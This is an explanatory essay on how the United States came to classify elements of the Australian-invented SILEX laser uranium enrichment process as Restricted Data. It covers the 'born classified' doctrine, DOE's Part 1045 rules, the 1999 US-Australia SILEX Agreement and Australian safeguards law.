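# The classification of SILEX, a privately developed uranium enrichment technology, as Restricted Data

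## What is SILEX, and why do governments guard ways of enriching uranium?

SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation) is a process for enriching uranium with lasers. A private Australian company, Silex Systems, developed it in Sydney in the 1990s. In June 2001 the US Secretary of Energy classified "certain elements" of the process as Restricted Data, the American legal category for secret information about nuclear weapons, the production of the materials that go into them, and the use of those materials for energy. The announcement in the Federal Register (2001) is a few sentences long and does not identify the elements.

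Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of one element whose atoms differ slightly in weight. About 99.3 per cent of it is uranium-238, and nearly all the rest, about 0.7 per cent, is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most commercial reactors need fuel with a larger share of uranium-235, typically 3 to 5 per cent, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026). Enrichment raises that share. It is difficult because the two isotopes are chemically almost identical, so plants must rely on tiny physical differences to separate them.

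Uranium enriched far enough past reactor grade becomes weapons grade, as Michael Goldsworthy, the chief executive of Silex Systems, told a parliamentary committee (Australian House of Representatives, *Developing Australia's non-fossil fuel energy industry*, 2006). Most of the work is done by the time the uranium is reactor fuel. Of a thousand atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. To make reactor fuel at 4 per cent, a plant has to remove roughly 825 of the other atoms. To go from there to 90 per cent, the usual figure for weapons, it has to remove fewer than 170 more. Real plants lose some uranium-235 along the way, but the conclusion is the same.

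A country that can make its own reactor fuel has also done much of the work needed to make a weapon, whatever its intentions. John Carlson, who headed Australia's safeguards office from 1989 to 2010, calls this "nuclear latency", meaning that a state has the potential to produce nuclear weapons but goes no further. His main example is Iran, which began its enrichment programme in secret during its war with Iraq and later defended it as peaceful. He adds that some commentators put Japan and Brazil in the same position. Governments that want to limit the number of such states therefore try to control both enrichment equipment and the knowledge of how to enrich uranium.

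### Why a smaller plant is a bigger worry

Gaseous diffusion was the first method the industry used on a large scale. Compressors force a uranium gas against porous membranes, and the slightly lighter molecules containing uranium-235 pass through a little more readily. Each pass separates so little that the plants grew enormous. Goldsworthy told the committee that they covered 50 to 70 acres each, and that the one at Paducah, Kentucky, consumed 0.5 per cent of all US electricity. Gas centrifuges, which supply today's market, spin the gas in a fast rotor inside a vacuum casing, separating the isotopes by their small difference in mass. They use much less power than diffusion plants, though Goldsworthy described them as extremely expensive to build.

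Laser enrichment separates isotopes using light rather than weight. The isotopes absorb slightly different wavelengths, so a laser of exactly the right colour gives energy to atoms or molecules containing one isotope and has little effect on the rest. The extra energy changes how those atoms or molecules behave, which makes it possible to separate them. Governments spent heavily on the idea. In his 2006 evidence, Goldsworthy listed American, Japanese, British, French, German and South African programmes that had together spent billions of dollars and failed, about half for economic reasons and half for technical ones.

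Silex claims that its process will cost less than diffusion or centrifuges and have a smaller environmental footprint. No commercial plant has yet tested these claims. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, issued a licence for a laser plant at Paducah on 30 November 2026, but the final decision to invest in it has yet to be made.

The qualities that would make such a plant a good investment also trouble arms-control experts. A compact plant that uses a modest amount of electricity is easier to hide than one that covers 70 acres and takes a noticeable share of a country's supply, and more governments could afford a cheap one. American officials had this fear long before anyone thought of SILEX. Richard Hewlett, the chief historian of the Department of Energy (DOE), described an early episode in an appendix to the House Committee on Government Operations'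 *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). In 1960 several American companies wanted to start research on the gas centrifuge. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then ran the weapons programme and regulated civilian nuclear power, could not simply refuse, because private firms in Western Europe had done much of the recent work and a refusal would have left American industry behind. But if centrifuges could make uranium-235 more cheaply in small, easily hidden plants, the American effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons might suffer.

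Four decades later, critics raised much the same objection to SILEX. Hoy (2013), in a report for Australian television, described anti-nuclear activists' alarm at the technology. At the 2006 hearing, committee members raised with Goldsworthy the fear that someone could enrich uranium in a suburban garage. He replied that the equipment would not fit in a garage and that even a smallish commercial plant would cost very roughly half a billion dollars. He also argued that SILEX was too complex to tempt renegade governments, which he said did not care about economics and had always chosen centrifuges over lasers.

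Goldsworthy refuted the idea that SILEX could be built in a garage, which was never a serious possibility. His second argument is weaker. He had an obvious interest in the answer, and his evidence came from years in which no laser process had worked on a commercial scale. Michael Hatton, a committee member, asked him whether things would be different once somebody had shown that it could be done. Goldsworthy answered by pointing to the size and complexity of the machinery. Yet he also told the committee that a diffusion or centrifuge plant would need a hundred such units where SILEX needed one, which rather supports the critics on scale. The history of the centrifuge does not help him much either. It was new and difficult in 1960, and by his own account it became the technology that proliferators choose.

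### The company

Silex Systems took up enrichment research after the Australian government had abandoned it. The government's nuclear research agency began work on enrichment in 1965 and spent about $100 million on it over two decades, mostly on centrifuges but also on lasers, according to the Australian House of Representatives' *Australia's uranium*. In the early 1980s four large Australian companies planned a commercial centrifuge plant. The Labor government that took office in 1983 declined to make the necessary agreements with the European owners of the technology and ordered the agency to end its enrichment research. Federal law has since barred the environment minister from approving an enrichment plant in Australia.

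Goldsworthy, a physicist with a doctorate from the University of New South Wales, had worked on laser projects there on the academic staff. He has been with the company since 1988, and Silex's *Board of Directors and Executive Management* names him as its founder. The company first traded as Australian Nuclear Enterprises. In 1990 it hired the Australian Nuclear Science and Technology Organisation (ANSTO), the successor to the old research agency, to examine a proof of concept for separating isotopes with lasers, and it signed similar contracts in 1992 and 1993. The American notice of 2001 dates the development of SILEX from 1992, but Goldsworthy dated the project from 1990 and said the process took its present form by the middle of the decade. The company's scientists also tried laser separation on chlorine, molybdenum, carbon, oxygen and silicon, but Silex describes uranium as the largest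 commercial market for isotopes.

SILEX legally belonged to a private firm, but it drew on the experience of a man who had done related work for the state. The Australian Senate's *DEST Question No. E676_05*, a written answer that ANSTO supplied to a senator, describes the arrangement. In 1994 the company leased laboratory space from ANSTO and hired some of its equipment. ANSTO also seconded to it Horst Struve, who had managed the agency's laser enrichment project. In a deed that accompanied the 1994 agreements, the parties recorded that the company was not relying, in a legal sense, on ANSTO's earlier work or on any future help from the government. Struve left ANSTO in 1998 to join Silex, which bought the leased equipment the same year. The company credits him and Goldsworthy jointly with the invention.

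Silex could not build a plant in Australia, so it looked to the United States. In 1996 the American enrichment company USEC bought the rights to evaluate and develop SILEX for uranium. USEC withdrew in 2003, and since 2006 Global Laser Enrichment (GLE), a US-based business now 51 per cent owned by Silex, has held the exclusive licence. Goldsworthy told the committee in 2006 that he would have preferred to enrich uranium in Australia "and make all the money", but did not expect to see that in his lifetime.

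### Two kinds of official secret

The United States has two separate systems for keeping information secret, and the one that covers most secrets would not normally affect a private laboratory. Presidents have run that system by executive order since 1940, when Franklin Roosevelt issued an order on information about military and naval installations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2022). The current rules are in Barack Obama's Executive Order 13526, printed in the White House's *Classified National Security Information*, and the information they protect is called national security information.

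Under the order, an authorised official must decide to classify information and be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the official must not classify it. Above all, the government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced. The order in force in 2001 contained the same condition. Jimmy Carter's 1978 order was more explicit about inventors. Officials could not classify the results of non-government research that used no classified information unless the government first acquired a proprietary interest in them.

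The other system rests on the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954. The act defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" three subjects: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material; and the use of that material to produce energy. Special nuclear material means plutonium and enriched uranium, so the second subject includes new ways of enriching uranium. The only exception is for data that the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category. The definition applies regardless of who did the research or who owns it. Steven Aftergood, who reported the SILEX decision in Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), gave the example of a private citizen who thinks of a nuclear weapon design and scribbles it on a napkin. The government could in theory claim a lawful right to seize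 the napkin.

The statute also requires no decision to classify. Information that fits the definition is Restricted Data as soon as somebody produces it, so specialists call it "born classified" or "born secret". Arvin Quist points out in *Security Classification of Information* that the government therefore cannot make something Restricted Data and can only release it. He also notes an odd result for private researchers. The Act allows anyone to generate Restricted Data but forbids passing it to unauthorised people, and a researcher who generates it could end up without permission to keep it. Secrecy under the presidential orders normally lapses with time, but Restricted Data stays secret until officials review and declassify it.

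Congress settled on this arrangement after a compromise failed. The first draft of the 1946 Act, which Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945, would have left basic science free and restricted only "related technical information". Scientists from the wartime bomb project had pressed for this kind of freedom, and Enrico Fermi warned that the United States would lose its lead unless research was "free and outside of control". But the senators could not find a workable line between science and technique. Early in 1946 they also learned of Soviet espionage against atomic projects in the United States and Canada, and the Secretary of War told them that the Espionage Act did not stop people from passing on military information they discovered privately. They dropped the distinction and wrote a definition that covered nearly everything. Hewlett found that the AEC rarely used the words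 "born classified" but relied on the idea throughout its existence, and applied it even to information that arose "in the mind of a private citizen working in his own home".

The argument for such a rule is that a discovery in this field might be so dangerous that the government cannot wait for an official to notice it. DOE made this argument in 1980, when it told Congress that the concept was as vital in an age of proliferation and terrorism as it had been after the war. In 2001, officials gave a similar reason for classifying SILEX, saying the process could help enrich uranium for weapons as well as for power plants. Aftergood criticized the decision as "a highly unusual infringement on freedom of speech".

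Global Laser Enrichment's *The Evolution of Laser Enrichment and Formation of GLE* still describes SILEX as the only privately owned technology classified under US law. Aftergood once made a similar claim, but Secrecy News later published a correction after present and former DOE officials recalled other cases. Whether or not it is unique, the case is strange because scientists at a private company in Sydney invented the process, and it became an American secret. If information about enrichment is secret from birth, the sensitive parts of SILEX were secret under American law as soon as Goldsworthy and Struve worked them out. It is then hard to see what the Secretary of Energy had left to decide in June 2001, or how an American statute could bind a laboratory in Australia.

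## How can the US government classify information it neither made nor owns?

The US government can classify a private enrichment process because the statutory definition of Restricted Data does not depend on who owns the information. DOE has since written a regulation, Part 1045 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, with rules for applying the definition and a separate procedure for private information. The statute and the regulation are not fully consistent, and this affects private inventors most.

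### What the definition covers

The Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data begins with the very broad phrase "all data concerning". Congress did not define "data", and "concerning" requires only a loose connection, so a calculation, a drawing or the record of a failed experiment could qualify.

The part about weapons would seldom apply to an enrichment company, because Congress defined an atomic weapon as a device, and enriched uranium is only a material that might go into one. The part about energy covers the material's later use in a reactor, and officials now presume that most information about civilian reactors is unclassified.

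Enriching uranium counts as producing special nuclear material, which includes uranium "enriched in the isotope 233 or in the isotope 235". Congress set no minimum level of enrichment, so the term covers reactor fuel enriched to 4 per cent as well as bomb material. To "produce" the material means to make or refine it, to separate it from other substances that contain it, or to make new special nuclear material. A plant that turns natural uranium, which the Act treats as "source material", into uranium richer in uranium-235 produces special nuclear material. Data about how to do this are therefore Restricted Data, even if the inventor only wanted to supply power stations.

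Congress made no exception for enrichment when it defined Restricted Data, although it made one for another term in the same list of definitions. It excluded enrichment equipment from the term "production facility" for some purposes, but not for exports.

The lack of an ownership test does not look like an oversight. In 1964, Congress added the words "whether owned by the Government or others" to the Act's stated purpose of government control of special nuclear material. Those words are about material, so they do not directly settle how the Act treats private ideas. But they show that Congress had private owners in mind by then, and it still left the definition of Restricted Data unchanged.

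### How officials apply the definition

The current Part 1045 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, applies to anyone who generates information that could be Restricted Data, according to its section on scope. An inventor can therefore come under it without a security clearance or a government contract.

Officials presume that new information meeting the definition is classified until the director of DOE's Office of Classification makes an initial determination. The director starts from two lists in the regulation, one of subjects presumed to be Restricted Data and one of subjects presumed unclassified. The first includes details of the critical steps or components in making nuclear materials. The second includes general descriptions of the same processes, the theory behind them, basic physics, and information about the civilian fuel cycle other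 than enrichment technology. The director may depart from these presumptions.

The director then weighs the harm that publication might do against its benefits. The harms include helping an adversary to produce weapons material, helping terrorists, exposing weaknesses in American weapons and damaging foreign relations. The benefits include the value of the information to public debate and economic growth, and any savings to government programmes. The director must also consider whether the information is so widely known that classifying it would make the system look less credible. The director may classify the information only if he or she reasonably expects that its release would cause "undue risk to the common defense and security", and must not classify it if there is significant doubt. The regulation also forbids officials to use classification to restrain competition, which could matter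 to a newcomer whose process threatened established producers.

The statutory definition covers harmless and dangerous data alike and includes none of this balancing. DOE has in effect added a test of harm.

Under section 1045.90, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy, not the director, can classify private information. They must do so in writing and cannot delegate the decision. DOE must then publish a notice in the Federal Register. The notice need not reveal any details, and it must protect both national security and the interests of the private party. A notice that described the process could give away the company's trade secrets.

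### Secret from birth, or from the signature?

There are good arguments for and against the view that information can be born classified. In its favor, the Atomic Energy Act does not mention a signature, and the presumption of secrecy covers all new information within the definition of Restricted Data, with no exception for private work. The Department of Energy (DOE) took this view of its own powers in *Information Classification* (1997), which first proposed the present system. DOE explained that nearly fifty years of declassification had reduced Restricted Data to five areas of technology, including isotope separation. In a mature field, officials would judge anything truly new by published criteria. DOE wrote that this approach "de-emphasizes, but does not abolish" the idea that information is born classified. Only Congress could abolish it, by amending the Act.

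The argument that private information is not fully classified until the Secretary signs rests on the wording of Part 1045. The regulation describes classification as an "act or process" and defines classified information as information that officials have "determined" to be Restricted Data. It also states that the classification of private information "may only be done in writing". If a private idea were already fully classified, the Secretary's signature would add nothing. The ban on delegation would also fail to protect the inventor, who would be bound before any senior official had looked at the idea.

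Most of this can be reconciled if the presumption protects a new idea provisionally from the start and the Secretary then decides whether the protection should last. This is probably the most sensible reading, but Part 1045 does not explain how the Secretary's decision fits with the director's. The presumption lasts until the director makes an initial determination, yet the director has no authority to classify private information. Part 1045 also sets no deadline for the Secretary. When an agency refers new information that existing guidance does not cover, the director must report the result within 90 days. No such deadline applies for a private inventor, so the presumption could last for years because nobody acted.

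The difference matters most to someone who publishes before the Secretary signs. If the idea was secret from birth, that person has disclosed Restricted Data and could face the criminal sanctions described in the standard warning on such documents. If secrecy begins with the signature, the person has only published their own work. A court would have to consider separately the free-speech and property objections to punishing them.

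### From the 1997 proposal to the 2026 withdrawal

DOE proposed the special procedure for private information in January 1997, under Secretary Hazel O'Leary, as part of what it called its Openness Initiative. The proposal responded to several reviews of DOE's secrecy policy, including a 1995 National Academy of Sciences review that recommended "high fences around narrow areas". DOE traced its existing power to classify private information to the statutory definition of Restricted Data, and described the new section, then numbered 1045.21, as a limit on who could use that power.

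DOE does not seem to have expected to use its proposed section on private information much. When it estimated the proposal's cost to business, it assumed that private bodies producing documents with Restricted Data would do so under government contracts and pass on the expense. But the section concerned people with no such contract.

The final rule followed in December 1997. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) prints the section as it stood before DOE's later rewrite. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary had to make the determination "personally and in writing", and DOE had to word the public notice to protect national security and the private party. The proposal had not included this condition on the notice. The section's first sentence, "DOE may classify RD which is privately generated", assumed that the information was already Restricted Data (RD) before DOE classified it. That makes sense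 only if such information is Restricted Data from the moment it is created, but the next sentence, which required the Secretary's determination, suggested that it is not.

The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) reorganised the whole of Part 1045, with effect from January 2019. The section on private information became 1045.90, which DOE described as "reworded for clarity". The new version drops the word "personally", though the ban on delegation has the same effect. Its opening sentence now says that DOE may classify privately generated *information* as Restricted Data, so it no longer assumes that the information is Restricted Data already. This slightly strengthens the argument that the signature is what classifies the information. But DOE would surely have said so if it had meant to change a doctrine that it thought only Congress could abolish.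 Nobody seems to have pressed the point either, as the one relevant comment DOE received on the whole proposal was about the deadline for appeals under the Freedom of Information Act.

Some of the other changes in 2018 weakened outside checks more. In 1997 DOE had proposed to prepare a publishable justification for each decision and give it to anyone who asked. In 2018 it deleted the section on justifications because, it said, the criteria already gave the rationale. It also dropped an annual report that only one person had requested since 1997. DOE had wanted an Openness Advisory Panel to vouch for decisions it could not fully explain, but the panel had already lapsed in 2006. DOE also added the terrorism criterion and raised the minimum protection for information under review from Confidential to Secret. This time it did not assume that private Restricted Data came only from contractors,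 and it named those whose operations involve isotope separation among the "very small" number of private bodies affected.

In July 2026, Part 1045 nearly acquired an expiry date of July 2031. Donald Trump had ordered the Department of Energy (DOE) and other agencies to add expiry dates to many of their energy regulations, so that each would lapse unless officials renewed it. DOE's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), published in May, would have given most of the 28 parts on its list one year. Seven, including Part 1045, would have received five years because they help to protect classified information, nuclear facilities and staff.

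DOE had issued this as a direct final rule, a faster procedure for changes that an agency expects nobody to oppose. Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) reports that DOE withdrew the rule on 9 July, four days before it was due to take effect, after receiving opposing comments. One commenter had complained that regulations could expire automatically even if DOE never held the public consultations it promised. The withdrawal left Part 1045 unchanged. But DOE had published an identical proposal on the same day in May as the direct final rule and did not withdraw it, so Part 1045 could still be given an expiry date.

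If Part 1045 did lapse, private inventors could end up worse off. The statutory definition of Restricted Data would remain, but the regulation's requirements for a decision by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary and for a public notice would disappear unless DOE replaced them.

### How far the power reaches

The government's power to classify privately developed information as Restricted Data might not extend beyond the United States. Under section 1045.45 of *Management of Restricted Data*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary must decide whether information "privately generated by persons in the United States", outside a government contract, is Restricted Data. Read strictly, this gives them no authority over a private laboratory abroad. But the phrase is in a list of officials' duties, and section 1045.90, which sets out the power itself, has no geographical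 limit. Officials could argue that the Secretary must decide domestic cases and is also allowed to decide foreign ones.

The rule's history does not settle whether the authority extends beyond the United States. The old section 1045.21, in force when the Secretary classified SILEX in 2001, had no geographical limit either. But when DOE explained its 1997 proposal, it described the authority as covering people "in the U.S.", which suggests that its officials were thinking of domestic inventors.

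The statutory definition of Restricted Data includes information from abroad. DOE treats information about other countries' nuclear programmes as Restricted Data until it and the Director of National Intelligence agree to move it to a separate category that is easier for intelligence agencies to handle. They cannot move classified information about the Tripartite Gas Centrifuge, the enrichment project of Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. American officials must therefore protect what they know about a foreign plant, but this does not mean that American law binds the engineers who built it. To bind them, the United States would need another legal basis, such as a contract or a treaty with their government.

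Publishing information does not necessarily prevent it from being classified. The regulation has an exception for information that is already widespread in the open literature, but it applies to new information in subjects that DOE has previously declassified. In 1997, DOE gave the example of a breakthrough in reprocessing reactor fuel, a subject whose established technology was already public. Enrichment is still a classified subject, so how widely the information has spread is only one factor the director weighs. An unauthorised release does not automatically declassify information, but DOE will consider declassifying it if the release is authoritative or credible enough. People with access to Restricted Data must not confirm that a published claim is accurate or classified, because doing so could cause more damage than the publication did.

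Under classification by compilation, officials may also classify a collection of unclassified facts if its selection, arrangement or completeness adds enough value. They may do the same with two or more facts that reveal a secret only in combination. The 1997 proposal had no section on compilation, but the contents list in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) includes one. For enrichment, this means that a private researcher could in principle assemble Restricted Data entirely from published papers. The ordinary procedure leaves compilation decisions to trained classifiers or the director and does not mention private authors. Since section 1045.90 covers all privately generated information, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary would probably still have to sign any decision to classify a private author's compilation.

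### A private laboratory finds a new method

Suppose a small company in Ohio uses its own money to separate silicon isotopes for the electronics industry. None of its staff has a security clearance. Silicon is not special nuclear material, so the company's ordinary research does not concern the production of such material. Then one of its physicists works out that a variant of the method should enrich uranium, and writes ten pages of notes. The notes meet the statutory definition of Restricted Data, and under Part 1045 they are presumptively classified as soon as they are written, even though nobody in the government knows they exist.

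The company already has duties. Anyone with material that potentially contains Restricted Data must protect it at the highest level it might warrant and mark it as a working paper. Anyone who wants to publish such material must have DOE review it first. Before 2018, authorised holders had to submit possible Restricted Data for evaluation only if they believed they had some. DOE dropped that condition because people's judgement "may be unreliable". The new wording may be safer, but a silicon company in Ohio would have to know about Part 1045 to follow it.

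A company that has heard of it still has no approved way to store or send secrets, and a letter describing the method would itself contain the sensitive information. The sensible course is to write to the Office of Classification in general terms and ask what to do. The director tries to answer within 60 days.

Suppose that DOE then collects the notes and the director reviews them. The fact that the company has found a new method is probably unclassified, as is an outline of the theory. The details of the critical steps are presumptively Restricted Data. Because the method is new, the director cannot argue that it is already widely known. The prospect of cheaper reactor fuel favours publication, while the risk that the details might help a foreign weapons programme favours secrecy. If significant doubt remains, the rules do not allow the director to recommend classification, and the company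 should be free to publish.

Otherwise the case goes to the Secretary or Deputy Secretary, who signs a written determination. The details would probably be classified as Secret, the middle of three levels, since DOE's 1997 proposal listed "key features of uranium enrichment technologies" as an example of that level. A notice appears in the Federal Register, but it might be only a few sentences long and reveal little more than that the government has classified part of someone's process.

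The company can ask DOE to declassify the information, as any member of the public can. If its staff obtain access to Restricted Data, they can also bring a formal challenge. DOE decides in either case. The last official to hear a formal challenge is the head of DOE's environment, health, safety and security office, who would review a determination signed by one of the department's two most senior officials. The interagency panel that hears appeals about national security information has no jurisdiction over Restricted Data.

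The physicist might instead post the notes online before anyone at DOE has seen them. The Secretary could still classify the contents, and the posting would not by itself declassify them. But the director would have to consider how many people had copied the notes, and a Federal Register notice might alert others to their importance.

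## How did the United States and Australia come to classify SILEX?

The announcement that parts of SILEX were secret came in June 2001, five years after the contract that took the technology to the United States. In the years between, the two governments signed a treaty specifically for SILEX, and Australia prepared to restrict it under its own law. Published accounts give three different years for the classification.

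### The deal with USEC

In 1996 the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), then owned by the federal government, bought the rights to evaluate SILEX and develop it further. The government sold USEC to private investors two years later. Silex kept ownership of its invention and USEC only ever held rights to use it, although Secrecy News wrote in 2001 that USEC had "acquired" the process.

In the first phase of the work, Silex demonstrated the technology to USEC's specialists, according to the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office's *Annual Report 1999-2000* (2000). Carts-Powell (2000) reported in *Laser-Based Uranium Enrichment Work Reaches Milestone, Gains Further Funding* that Silex had completed a research milestone, for which USEC would pay $2.5 million that February and $0.25 million later in the spring. USEC held the exclusive commercial rights and, if the later phases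 succeeded, could build a plant in the United States and sell the enriched uranium to power companies.

Joint development required Silex to send its results to the United States and USEC to send its improvements back to Sydney. Those improvements would be American data about producing enriched uranium, which the United States could not share with a foreign laboratory unless the two governments had agreed to it.

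### A treaty for one process

The United States shares nuclear technology through agreements under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, and it signed one with Australia in July 1979. Bill Clinton (1999) explained in *Message to the Congress* that this agreement did not permit transfers of Restricted Data or "sensitive nuclear technology" unless an amendment or a separate agreement provided for them. The governments chose a separate agreement. SILEX still depends on the separate agreement because the general agreement that replaced the 1979 one in 2010 also excludes Restricted Data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Australia Civilian Nuclear Cooperation*.

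Clinton considered the text of the proposed agreement in the White House's *Presidential Determination No. 00-03* (1999), dated 25 October. Three days later Andrew Peacock, the Australian ambassador in Washington, and Richard Stratford, who ran the State Department's nuclear energy office, signed the *Agreement for Cooperation Between Australia and the United States of America*, usually called the SILEX Agreement. Clinton sent it to Congress on 3 November for review periods of 30 and then 60 days in session, and it entered into force on 24 May 2000. Silex's own history mistakenly gives May 2000 as the date of signing, which has probably added to the confusion about dates.

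The treaty is narrow. It defines "SILEX technology" as "the particular process" for separating uranium isotopes by laser excitation that Silex Systems, identified by its Australian registration number, had invented and had developed with USEC. The treaty therefore does not cover the company's work on silicon and carbon, or other people's laser processes. Each government also kept the right to develop similar enrichment technology, as long as it did not use information received from the other under the agreement.

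The governments copied the American definition of Restricted Data almost word for word, though each can remove its own data from the category by declassifying them. Australia thus accepted, for SILEX, a definition from a foreign statute that applies regardless of who owns the information.

Sensitive nuclear technology is information that is not public, is not Restricted Data, and is important to designing, building, running or maintaining a sensitive nuclear facility, such as an enrichment plant. The United States and Australia can add other information to this category by agreement.

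Little of SILEX seems to belong in this second category. An unpublished fact that would help someone enrich uranium is already data concerning the production of special nuclear material, so it must be Restricted Data unless the government concerned has declassified it. Read literally, the second category would hold little more than declassified facts that nobody had yet published. The governments seem to have expected officials to decide which category applied case by case. Before sending any information, the supplying government must tell the other which category it belongs to.

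Only people with a security clearance may see Restricted Data, and the receiving government must first investigate their loyalty, integrity, trustworthiness and character. It must also assure the sender that the recipient needs the information. Papers must be sent in double sealed envelopes or similar wrapping, and electronic messages must be encrypted. The rules for sensitive nuclear technology are lighter. Users do not need a clearance, but they need a lawful reason to have it and must acknowledge their duty to protect it. They may store or send it by any method that reasonably keeps it confidential.

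Other rules apply to both categories. The receiving government must protect information at least as well as the sender does. It must also comply with any restrictions the sender thinks necessary, including limits on circulation and on who may see the information. Neither government may let the information go to unauthorised people, or beyond its own jurisdiction without the other's consent. A government that loses anything must tell the other immediately and investigate. Officials from each country may visit the other to see how it carries out these rules.

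Australia agreed to limit work on its territory to research and development. Building an enrichment plant there would require an amendment, which Clinton told Congress the United States would treat as a completely new agreement. The United States agreed that nobody would use SILEX for military purposes, though DOE later classified it under a law that Congress first wrote to protect the atomic bomb. Clinton acknowledged that American agencies had weighed the drawbacks of this restriction. Uranium from a SILEX plant could not be used in weapons or naval reactors, or to help produce tritium for the weapons programme, so DOE would have to make sure that other enrichment methods remained available.

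If either government breaks the main undertakings, the other may stop cooperating and demand the return of its information and equipment, though it must pay fair market value for what it takes back. The United States has the same right if Australia explodes a nuclear device. The agreement has no matching clause about American explosions, since the United States was already a nuclear-weapon state. It lasts 30 years, until May 2030, unless the governments extend it. The secrecy rules continue after that as long as either country holds information they cover.

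On the day they signed the treaty, Stratford and Peacock also exchanged letters about information that had already gone to the United States. They agreed that the treaty would cover any of it that was "subsequently determined by the Parties to constitute Restricted Data" or sensitive nuclear technology. This is hard to reconcile with the doctrine that information is born classified, under which Restricted Data is classified from the start, without any determination. On that view, Silex had been sending Restricted Data to the United States for up to three years, although the only agreement then in force did not permit such transfers.

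The letters make it very unlikely that either government had formally classified SILEX by October 1999, even if "determined" here means "recognised". A defender of the doctrine could read it that way, and may be right that the officials were only going to confirm a status the information already had.

### Australia's own law

Australia could control Silex's work in Sydney without the treaty, under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation (Safeguards) Act, which took effect on 31 March 1987, before Goldsworthy joined the company. Parliament passed the Act to carry out Australia's obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its agreements with other countries. The Act requires a permit to possess or transport nuclear material and related equipment, and a separate authority to communicate information contained in "associated technology", its term for sensitive nuclear know-how. The foreign minister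 grants these permissions but has delegated most of the work to the Director of Safeguards, who was then John Carlson. The minister kept the power to make declarations and orders.

The Act applies to private people as well as the government. In its annual report for 1999-2000, Carlson's office listed private laboratories, universities and patent attorneys among those it regulated. Under a 1988 amendment to the patent law, the Patent Office can refer an application to the Director of Safeguards if it might reveal associated technology. The Director can order the application to lapse if the applicant had no authority to communicate the information when applying.

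So Australian law, like the Atomic Energy Act, could restrict an invention that the government neither made nor owned, but the two laws differed in when the restriction began. The safeguards office explained that it would have to classify SILEX as associated technology if the process "proves practicable" for enriching nuclear material, or if its details might help others working on enrichment. The American definition does not depend on whether a technology works or would be useful to someone. Notes on a failed experiment could therefore be Restricted Data in the United States but unrestricted in Australia, unless Australian officials thought others could learn from the failure.

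In mid-2000 the Australian government had not yet classified SILEX. The safeguards office expected to do so "in the near future" and was assessing the project's progress with American officials. It reported that no associated items of Australian origin were overseas, although USEC's specialists had already seen a demonstration of the process. The office had granted no new authorities to communicate associated technology that year, and 17 were in force nationwide.

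Before the formal decision, the office had already put security measures in place to keep unauthorised people away from the technology. Its inspectors regularly checked how Silex protected "potentially sensitive information" and were satisfied. This was a considerable task for an office with seven professional staff working on nuclear matters, but it was easier because Silex rented space inside the secure area at Lucas Heights, the government's nuclear research site near Sydney. The Act's controls on associated technology did not yet apply, so the office probably relied largely on the company's cooperation. Silex had good reason to cooperate, since it could not continue with USEC unless both governments were satisfied.

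The last steps followed within a year. According to *Output B Bilateral Safeguards*, a chapter of the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office's next annual report, the two governments put security arrangements for SILEX transfers in place in September 2000 and revised them in May 2001. That month they also finished a joint classification guide to give SILEX equivalent protection in both countries. Officials use such guides to determine which facts about a subject are secret.

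By 30 June 2001 the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office counted SILEX equipment among the nuclear items it controlled. Its *Annex B Associated Items within Australia* lists the equipment's intended use as "Research, Enrichment", alongside entries for two research reactors and some dismantled centrifuge components that were presumably left over from the government's abandoned enrichment programme.

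According to the Australian Parliament's *Australia's bilateral safeguards*, Carlson later told the committee that had questioned Goldsworthy in 2006 that only named, security-vetted individuals could have access to SILEX. The office could also limit the research itself, whereas an American classification decision restricts who may know something. Critics had claimed that the process could produce very highly enriched uranium. Carlson disputed this, said that Silex had not tried to find out, and added, "We would not authorise it."

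The Medical Association for the Prevention of War, an Australian doctors' group, thought that even this was too permissive and told the committee that the government should close the project. It argued that Australia could not consistently campaign against the spread of nuclear weapons while hosting research on a cheaper way to enrich uranium at a publicly funded site. Carlson said that he was pleased to have Silex at Lucas Heights because security there was strong. That addressed the risk of theft, but the doctors did not want anyone to develop the process.

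### The American announcement

Joseph Mahaley, the acting director of DOE's Office of Security and Emergency Operations, signed the American notice on 19 June 2001. It appeared in the Federal Register on 26 June.

Mahaley announced that the Secretary of Energy had decided to classify as Restricted Data "certain privately generated information" about a new way of enriching uranium. He explained that the regulation on private information required DOE to tell the public. He said that Silex had been developing the process since 1992, that USEC had bought the rights to it in 1996, and that the classified information concerned "certain elements of the SILEX process".

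The phrase "certain elements" suggests that the Secretary had classified only part of the process, which would fit DOE's usual practice. The joint guide had presumably separated the secret details from the rest a month earlier. Mahaley did not say whether DOE considered everything else about SILEX free to publish.

Mahaley also did not identify the elements, which is understandable because a list of the important parts would have told competitors and foreign governments where to look. Other omissions are harder to justify. He gave no reason for the Secretary's decision and did not state its date or the level of classification. He described Silex as an Australian company but did not mention the treaty, the joint guide or the Australian government's role. None of this information could have helped anyone build a laser plant, and the Australian safeguards office had already written openly about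 the treaty and its own security measures.

The description of the information as "privately generated" was also debatable, because the US government owned the corporation that Silex worked with for the first two years of the contract. DOE might have tried to argue that some of the results came from work under a government contract, in which case the special procedure, with its public notice, would not have applied to them. DOE did not make this argument, so the decision was more public than it might have been.

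On the day the notice appeared, Steven Aftergood reported in Secrecy News that a DOE official had described the process as "non-adversarial" and said that the owners would not contest it. The notice was the first that DOE had published under the rule on private information.

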